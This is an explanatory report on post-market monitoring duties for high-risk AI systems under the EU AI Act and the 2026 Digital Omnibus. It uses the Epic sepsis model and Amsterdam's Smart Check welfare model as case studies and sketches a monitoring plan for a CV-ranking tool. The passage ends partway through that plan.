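# Post-market monitoring and information sharing for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

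## Who makes, uses and supervises a high-risk AI system

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps control a surgical robot. A company that sells such a system must check and document it before sale and monitor it afterwards. Post-market monitoring means collecting and analysing experience with a system in use to find out whether it needs correcting. The company rarely sees its system at work and often did not build all of it, so the Act also requires the organisations that use the system and the suppliers of its parts to pass on information.

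In the summer of 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended parts of this scheme through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed most of the high-risk duties.

### Product law, applied to AI

The AI Act follows the pattern the EU uses to regulate lifts, toys and medical devices. Legislators set requirements, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and public authorities police the market afterwards. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a provider needs, among other things, a risk management system, logs, proper data governance and human oversight before it can sell a high-risk system. It must also enter the system in an EU database and supply instructions for use, which explain how to operate and monitor the system. Technical standards are to fill in the detail. They are voluntary,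 but a company that follows an officially recognised ("harmonised") standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

A high-risk AI system undergoes a conformity assessment before it is sold. If the AI is in a product with its own EU safety law, the provider follows the procedure in that law, which then includes the AI requirements, under the amended Article 43(3) as reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This often involves a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. For hiring software, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Among the uses in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, as the European Parliament and Council note in recital 43 of the Omnibus. A hiring tool can therefore reach its first customer without anyone outside the company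 having examined it, so what people find out later matters a good deal.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk under Article 6 is through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* describes two conditions that must both be met. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the listed laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that works out the order in which a lift stops at different floors is not a safety component, because it only optimises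 performance; Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) takes this example from the Commission's draft guidelines.

The Omnibus narrowed this route. Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I, where very little of the Act applies directly, so Article 72 (monitoring) and Article 73 (incident reports) will not bind a maker of industrial robots as such. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A, where the Commission may lift particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 if the sector's own law protects people at least as well. It cannot lift Articles 72 and 73, but a manufacturer may include its AI monitoring in a system it already runs under the sector's law.

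The other route depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider says it is meant for. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts this first in its checklist. Annex III names eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. CV-sorting software is one of the Commission's standard examples. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, class tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. Skadden adds that a tool producing "suitability" scores is high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision.

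Article 6(3) lets providers treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and they document their reasoning. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. A tool that scores job applicants on their working lives almost certainly does, so the classification of tools that rank candidates is largely settled. The guidelines are not binding, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, says authorities will use them as their starting point. It also reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

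### A CV-ranking tool and the companies behind it

Suppose a small software firm sells a CV-ranking tool. An employer uploads a job description and a few hundred applications. The tool reads and scores each CV, then returns a ranked list from which a recruiter chooses people to interview. To read the CVs, the tool uses a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and form part of many systems. The firm pays for access to this model, which another company developed and a cloud company runs on its servers. The firm wrote the instructions to the model, the scoring rules and the screens that the recruiter sees.

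The firm is the provider, meaning the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It holds that role even though the most capable part of its product came from another company. The employer is the deployer, an organisation using an AI system under its own authority. The model developer and the cloud company are input suppliers, third parties whose model, data, software or service the provider uses in its system. Together they make up the AI value chain. The model by itself is not an AI system, so it cannot be a high-risk one. The European Commission points out that a model becomes part of a system only with further components, such as a user interface. The small firm therefore has the duties of a high-risk provider, while the much larger model developer, which understands the model best, has different and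 lighter duties.

Under Article 25(1), which the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives in its amended form, the employer becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on the tool, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. On a natural reading, the last condition applies when a personnel department uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank applicants, quite possibly without anyone there realising that this makes the employer a provider. The chatbot's original provider must then help the new one with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

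In the simple case, with everyone in their original role, the main flows of information are these.

| Who tells | Whom | What | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | 53(1)(b) |
| Model developer, cloud company | The firm | Information, technical access and help set out in a written agreement | 25(4) |
| The firm | The employer | Instructions for use | 13 |
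| The employer | The firm | Relevant observations from use; risks and serious incidents | 26(5), 72 |
| The employer | Market surveillance authority | Risks and serious incidents | 26(5) |
| The firm | The employer | Corrective action, including withdrawal or recall | 20 |
| The firm | Market surveillance authority | Serious incidents | 73 |
| Market surveillance authority | Bodies protecting fundamental rights | Documents about the system, on request | 77 |

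A serious incident is, roughly, a malfunction or other event that leads directly or indirectly to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Job applicants are not in the table, although a bad ranking harms them. An applicant who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the authority under Article 85, but applicants may not suspect a breach when one occurs.

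### Which authority supervises whom

A market surveillance authority is the national body that supervises products, including AI systems, once they are on the market. It can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to correct or withdraw a system. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to some finished systems. The Office now has exclusive competence where the same company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and the administration of justice. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law. If the model developer in the example sold its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that company and receive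 its incident reports, under the new Article 75(1a). An employer using the tool would remain under national supervision. The small firm's tool has a different developer from its model, so a national authority supervises the tool while the Commission supervises the model. A fault in the model that affects the ranking therefore concerns both authorities.

Member states had to designate national authorities by 2 August 2025, but not all are in place. In July 2026, the process was still expected to go on for months or years, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Staffing is also a concern. In December 2025, the Commission told member states that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 more full-time staff for its new role, 15 of whom it could redeploy from elsewhere in the Commission. National authorities would need the equivalent of 117 to do the same work. These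 figures come from Commission slides, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), and concern the proposal as it then stood.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. By late 2025 neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Commission proposed that the rules apply a set interval after it confirmed by formal decision that enough standards and guidance existed, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and Council kept only the fixed dates. They signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

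The requirements for Annex III systems, such as the CV-ranking tool, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally set. Those for AI in Annex I products, such as the surgical robot, apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of twelve months.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, have formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the postponement does not cover them. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this is still the general starting date for the Act under Article 113. The amended Article 113 delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph about guidelines. Those sections contain the classification rule, the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 25 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which no exception in Article 113 mentions.

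However, neither article has anything to apply to yet, because both concern high-risk AI systems and only Article 6, in the delayed Section 1, can make a system high-risk. The Commission likewise argued, in slides that the Council of the EU circulated, that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, and that duties elsewhere in the Act may already be in force but "do not yet have practical effect". The slides discuss Article 86 and the proposal rather than the final law, but the final law delays the same three sections, so the same reasoning applies. No court has ruled on this, though it is hard to see a counterargument.

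Articles 72 and 73 need no starting date of their own because they apply from the day a system becomes high-risk, with no further grace period. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which must exist before sale. A firm that releases a new hiring tool on 2 December 2027 will therefore need its plan by then. One sentence of Article 72 already binds the Commission, requiring it to publish guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to use it before 2 December.

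In December 2026, therefore, the small firm has no duty under the Act to monitor its tool, and the employer has no duty under it to report what it sees. The Act's bans on certain practices do apply, as do its transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, so only the first row of the table has any effect at this point. Developers whose models were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Data protection law and the law against discrimination in hiring still cover the tool, as they did before the Act.

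### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111(2), some high-risk systems will remain outside the Act even after the new dates. For a system that was on the market before the high-risk rules began, the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly from then on. The article refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", which is imprecise because parts of that chapter started earlier. The sensible reading is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

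The exemption is wider than it first looks because it applies to a type of system, not to each copy. According to recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the date may continue selling others of the same type and model without additional obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. If the firm sells its first CV-ranking tool in October 2027, it could sell the same tool to new employers in 2029 without a monitoring plan. Those employers would also have no duty under the Act to monitor it, since "operators" includes deployers.

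How long this lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, which is hard to decide for software that runs on a rented model. Cloud companies retire old models, so the firm will eventually have to move its tool to a new one. Recital 39 does not cover this case. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment. A tool from before the deadline never had such an assessment, so the definition fits it awkwardly. Replacing the model, which does all the tool's reading, looks like a significant change of design by any ordinary standard. But the firm would have an obvious interest in arguing otherwise, and there would be no monitoring data to settle the matter.

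Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed, so a version of the tool made for town halls would come under the Act by then. Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems listed in Annex X have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. Private employers have no such deadline, so an old hiring tool they use can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely if its design never changes significantly.

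## Harms that testing missed: a sepsis alert and a welfare-fraud model

No company has yet had to monitor a high-risk system under the Act, so evidence of what pre-release checks can miss must come from elsewhere. Epic Systems, an American software company, and the city of Amsterdam each tested a predictive system, liked the results and used it on real people. Both systems then did worse than the tests had suggested. In the EU, a sepsis alert like Epic's would probably be high-risk as medical device software, and a welfare-fraud model like Amsterdam's would probably fall under the public benefits part of Annex III.

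### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis until it is well advanced. More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic, which in 2018 released a model meant to warn doctors sooner. The model gave every inpatient a risk score from 0 to 100, updated about every 15 minutes from the patient's record. Each hospital chose the score at which staff would receive an alert, and Epic suggested setting it between 5 and 8. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

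The usual measure of such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system that used the model, tested it on their own patients and got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

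The Michigan team studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases (67%). Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 cases the model caught, only 183 were in patients who had not received timely antibiotics, though an early warning is most useful for patients whom doctors are not already treating.

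Singh traced the gap between the two AUROC figures to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong. Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study.

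*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, scored the model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.87 using every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 using only those made before a patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study also excluded predictions made after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so it had partly learned to detect doctors' own suspicion. This raises its score on historical records, but an alert based on that suspicion tells doctors what they already think. Epic could have run the same comparison before release.

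### Other hospitals and a pandemic

Epic had built the model on records from three health organisations. Elsewhere, its accuracy varied considerably between hospitals, according to a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases at two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Version 1 applied the same fixed formula at every hospital, although hospitals differ in how ill their patients are and how many develop sepsis.

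The mix of patients at a single hospital can also change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Over about six weeks, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, which explains some of the increase. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been no less accurate than the earlier ones. But many hospitals had designed their response to an alert for bacterial sepsis and were now applying it to people with a new viral disease, which was in effect a new use of the system that nobody had chosen.

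In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan Medicine switched off the alerts because nurses complained about how many there were. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data all change. A tool built on another company's model can also become outdated overnight when the supplier updates that model.

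### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The company replaced the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees, trained them on a standard clinical definition called Sepsis-3, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

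The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently in the background. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so Epic had largely fixed the original's worst fault.

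Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model also depends on the hospital's laboratory results. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and at Michigan that left 30% of sepsis cases without a reliable prediction before onset.

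The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters without showing anyone the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 for the same scores under three accepted definitions. A vendor could therefore honestly advertise an AUROC of 0.94 even if a customer using a different definition measured 0.85.

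Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it goes off, to spare staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend doing so. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of version 2 at three Massachusetts hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. It was 0.62 when judged prediction by prediction, which is closer to how clinicians experience the alerts, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who were developing sepsis tended to set off an early false alert, and the mute then hid the later alert that mattered. These hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, so others may get better results. But muting can cause harm even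 when it and the model both work as designed, and testing the model alone will not detect that harm.

### When people act on the output

An alert prompts treatment, which changes the outcome later used to judge the alert. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection. Doctors give preventive drugs to the people it flags, those people stay healthy, and the records then suggest that the model was wrong. The model therefore appears less accurate as it helps prevent more infections.

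The reverse case, in which a model harms patients and its measured performance improves, is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to find those likely to live longest and treats only them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die earlier than they would have with treatment, which makes the model's predictions look even better and raises its AUROC.

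The example is hypothetical, and the mathematical proof behind it covers a simplified setting, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Even so, it shows that a provider cannot tell a helpful system from a harmful one by tracking accuracy alone. The provider also has to know what people did with the output and what happened to those affected.

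Wong and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in their 2026 study. Sepsis-3, as they applied it, counts only patients for whom a clinician ordered antibiotics and a culture. An alert may lead a clinician to order both, which could help make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed level after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small.

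One remedy is to hide the score for some patients at random and compare them with the rest. This gives a clean measurement, but once staff rely on the alerts, patients without them may get worse care.

### Smart Check before its pilot

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and to be right more often about those it investigated. City staff screen applications and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the screening, which would make the city both provider and deployer under the Act. Much of what is known about the model comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the group its code and documents, and ran the group's tests on data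 it could not legally share.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant and sent anyone above 0.56 to an investigator. The facts did not include nationality or gender, though the designers knew that some of them might stand in for those traits. The designers also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. This was careful work by the standards of the field. The Dutch city of Rotterdam, which had a similar system, told the journalists it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

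The training data were a weak point. Amsterdam used past investigations because it could know whether an application contained errors only if someone had looked into it. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, and it could pick up any tendency among caseworkers to suspect one group too readily. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion. The firm with the CV-ranking tool will face a sharper form of the selection problem, because an employer finds out how the people it hired performed but learns nothing about those it rejected.

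The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The caseworkers' own decisions had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

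By another measure, the results were worse for Dutch applicants. Of those the model flagged, 39.6% had done nothing to warrant it, against 33.3% of the flagged non-Dutch applicants. It is mathematically impossible to equalise all such measures at once when groups actually differ in how often their applications need investigating. Amsterdam therefore had to choose among them, and its choice of the one that spreads the burden of wrongful investigation evenly is defensible.

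To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the opposite. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

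The city wrote in its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated people more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, believed the early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center.

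### Smart Check on live applications

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and a flag now led to a real investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, although the system was meant to reduce it, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem than under the old process. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the system.

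According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra investigations probably happened because half the cases in the model's training data were suspicious. A model trained on such data will overestimate how many ordinary applicants are suspicious, so the cut-off of 0.56 would have been too low, though easy to raise. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of two years earlier, or the correction may have overshot, and the published figures don't show which. The figures also come from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

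During the three-month pilot, Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no results from the old process over the same period to compare it with. If caseworkers had kept screening a random sample of applications, the city would have known whether people were worse off than under the old process, as well as whether the model fell short of its own test results.

### What a clean test can rule out

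Both problems were common enough to show up in a modest amount of data if someone looked in the right place. Testing can miss rare failures, however, simply because too few tests are run.

Suppose the small firm runs 3,000 test applications through its CV-ranking tool and finds no serious failure. Call the true probability of failure on a single application *p*. If the tests are independent of each other, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

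(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, so the firm's perfect record is compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses. The firm would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

This bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the applications that arrive later. If the firm generated its 3,000 applications from 30 templates, it has something closer to 30 independent tests. Epic's problem was that its test cases did not resemble later ones. The bound is also much looser for small groups. If 1% of applicants have a foreign vocational qualification, for example, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests concern them, and the tool could be failing nearly one in ten of those people.

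The rule also depends on someone being able to recognise a failure when they see it. Amsterdam's bias was a difference between groups, so nobody could have found it by looking at a single application. A tester needs about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the original one (17.7% against 13.7%) at the usual significance level. A three-month pilot in one city may not include that many people in every group, so chance could explain part of the reversal.

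Monitoring can also miss rare failures. If the tool fails on 1 application in 1,000, an employer that receives 300 applications has a 74% chance of encountering no failures and having nothing to report, even if it watches closely. Only a provider that pools reports from many employers can expect to see a pattern.

### Whether to rely on what happens after release

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that testing is limited in principle as well as by numbers. A company checks its product against expectations about risk that it has largely fixed in advance. Once the product is in circulation, harm may arise in ways that were "unforeseen or even unforeseeable". They think this is quite likely with AI, and they call such dangers uncertainties rather than risks, in the economist's sense that nobody can put a probability on them. Their clearest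 example is the AI agent, which plans its own steps towards a goal and may move into tasks its provider never considered. They conclude that, after release, getting every company in the value chain to share what the others need to deal with the harm matters more than having fixed a precise role for each company.

Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, through their membership of the think tank CERRE. CERRE states that they are not responsible for the paper's contents. But both companies sell models and cloud services to the kind of firm the Act regulates, so they have a stake in how the law divides duties along the AI supply chain.

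Most of the problems in the Epic and Amsterdam cases were unforeseen but not unforeseeable. Epic could have tested its model at more hospitals, against a clinical definition of sepsis, and with the doctors' own orders removed. Amsterdam already had the figures of 50% and 7%. The pandemic is a better example of something no test plan would have included, and the reversed bias may come closest to being unforeseeable, since it remains unexplained even in hindsight. The argument is therefore a good reason to monitor as well as test, but a poor reason to test less. A provider that says nobody could have known about a problem should have to show what it tried.

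There is also a moral objection to relying on monitoring, because its lessons come from people who have already been harmed. Some Amsterdam residents were investigated in the summer of 2023 because a model wrongly flagged them, and shelving the model in November did not help them. Monitoring can also be slow to reveal problems. Epic's customers used version 1 for about three years before the Michigan study appeared, and many kept using it for years afterwards.

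A provider can address much of this by controlling how many people it exposes at each step. It can first run the system silently, as Mass General Brigham did, so that nobody acts on the output. Then it can go live with a few users and expand only if the results stay good. If the CV tool fails on 1 application in 1,000, a first stage of 3,000 live applications would harm three people on average and have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. An immediate release to a million applicants would harm about 1,000. Starting small helps only if someone notices the failure and has the authority to stop the rollout.

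Article 60 of the Act allows such trials. A provider may test an Annex III system on real people before putting it on the market if it submits a plan to the market surveillance authority and the authority approves it. Where national law permits, 30 days without a reply counts as approval. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system recommends. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement cases, and can withdraw at any time. The provider must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

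For the CV-ranking tool, a sensible trial would begin with the recruiter reading every application as usual while the tool ranks them without showing the recruiter the results. Later, the recruiter could see the ranking but also interview a few low-ranked candidates chosen at random. This would give the firm evidence about people the tool would have turned away, which it can't get from ordinary sales. At 300 applications per vacancy, ten vacancies would provide 3,000 applications.

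Such a trial has its own weaknesses. Applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse, and those who do refuse may differ from the rest. In a welfare-fraud trial, people committing fraud would presumably be the first to decline, which would make the result unreliable. Silent running cannot show how recruiters or doctors will behave once they see the scores. Disregarding a bad ranking helps a candidate only while the job is still open. A trial also covers a limited period. Epic's alert had been on the market for about two years when COVID-19 arrived, so even a full twelve months of supervised testing before release would have ended long before the pandemic.

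## The provider's duty to monitor: a plan for a CV-ranking tool

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as anyone uses it. Under the Act's definition, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), monitoring must aim to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A provider that collects figures every quarter but never compares them with anything would not meet this definition.

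### What the four paragraphs require

Paragraph 1, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a documented monitoring system proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the product. Company size is not one of the criteria, so a ten-person firm whose tool ranks a million applicants a year needs more monitoring than a large company with a rarely used product. This is hard on the small firm, but applicants face the same risk whoever made the tool.

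Paragraph 2 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. "Actively" means the provider cannot just wait for complaints, which would be nearly useless for a hiring tool because rejected applicants seldom learn how it ranked them. "Systematically" presumably means using a consistent method, so that figures can be compared from one quarter to the next. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Paragraph 2 gives the provider no right to demand anything from a deployer, so what an employer must hand over depends on Article 26 and the sales contract. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities.

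The data must let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Articles 8 to 15, which cover much more than accuracy. Suppose the CV-ranking tool still ranks well, but recruiters have stopped reading CVs ranked below twentieth. The tool may have a problem with human oversight under Article 14, and the provider would miss it if the plan tracked only ranking quality.

Where relevant, monitoring must also cover interaction with other AI systems, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* page extends this to other devices and software. This is clearly relevant to hiring, because many applicants write their CVs with a chatbot. If the chatbot and the tool run on the same model, the tool might favour that model's style and rank people who wrote their own CVs lower, even though neither product had malfunctioned. The firm can check for this by having a chatbot rewrite some of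 its stored test CVs and comparing the scores. The recital also specifically covers systems that keep learning after sale. If the tool adjusted its scoring based on recruiters' clicks, the version in use in March would differ from the one the firm assessed in December.

Under paragraph 3, the provider must have a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Paragraph 4 applies to companies that already monitor under another law. A maker of surgical robots may add the AI elements to its medical device monitoring if the result protects people equally well. Banks and insurers may do the same with their systems for credit scoring and insurance pricing. No such law covers the small firm's hiring software, so the firm must set up a new monitoring system.

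*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's timeline, advises manufacturers to watch 2 August 2027, the date by which the Commission must specify which other duties sector law can replace. These could include risk management, logging and corrective action. A manufacturer could therefore have to monitor under Article 72 and act on the results under medical device law.

### Risk management, logs and the quality system

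The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes the risk management process that uses the monitoring data. Before sale, the firm lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its tool, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After sale, Article 9(2)(c) requires the firm to evaluate other risks that emerge from the monitoring data.

The legislators surely meant the firm to address new risks that monitoring reveals, but the drafting of Article 9(2) is slightly defective. Point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which are the ones foreseen at the start. Read literally, the firm must evaluate a new risk found through monitoring but need not do anything about it. However, the article also describes the process as iterative, so once the firm has found a risk, that risk is known and falls under point (a) in the next round.

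Logs supply part of the data. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, partly to make post-market monitoring easier, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A log entry for the CV tool might include the date, the vacancy, the tool and model versions, the score, the rank, and whether the recruiter opened the CV.

Six months is short for this purpose. If a gap between groups takes nine months to confirm, the firm will already have deleted the records from when it began. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the two main European standards organisations, goes further than the Act. Where a harm is irreversible, it requires providers to keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. Missing out on a job is plausibly an irreversible harm. Data protection law favours deletion,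 so the firm could reasonably remove names after six months and keep the versions, scores and ranks for longer.

Article 17(1)(h) requires the provider to include the monitoring system in its quality management system, the written procedures and responsibilities it uses to manage compliance. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe in detail how the provider evaluates performance after sale, including the monitoring plan. Because the provider assesses its own hiring tool, the first outsider to see the plan may be an official investigating a complaint.

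Recital 28 of the Omnibus extends the option of a simplified quality management system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises. This affects how a firm organises its quality system, but does not exempt any firm from the monitoring duty in Article 72.

### The core of a plan

The firm could start with a one-page plan for the CV tool. The Act sets no thresholds, so the firm has to choose its own, which might look like these.

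| What the firm measures | Source | How often | Threshold for action | Who decides | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates | Counts from each employer | Quarterly | At least 3 percentage points and 3 standard errors | Compliance lead | Find the cause and change the scoring; switch off ranking meanwhile if the tool is the likely cause |
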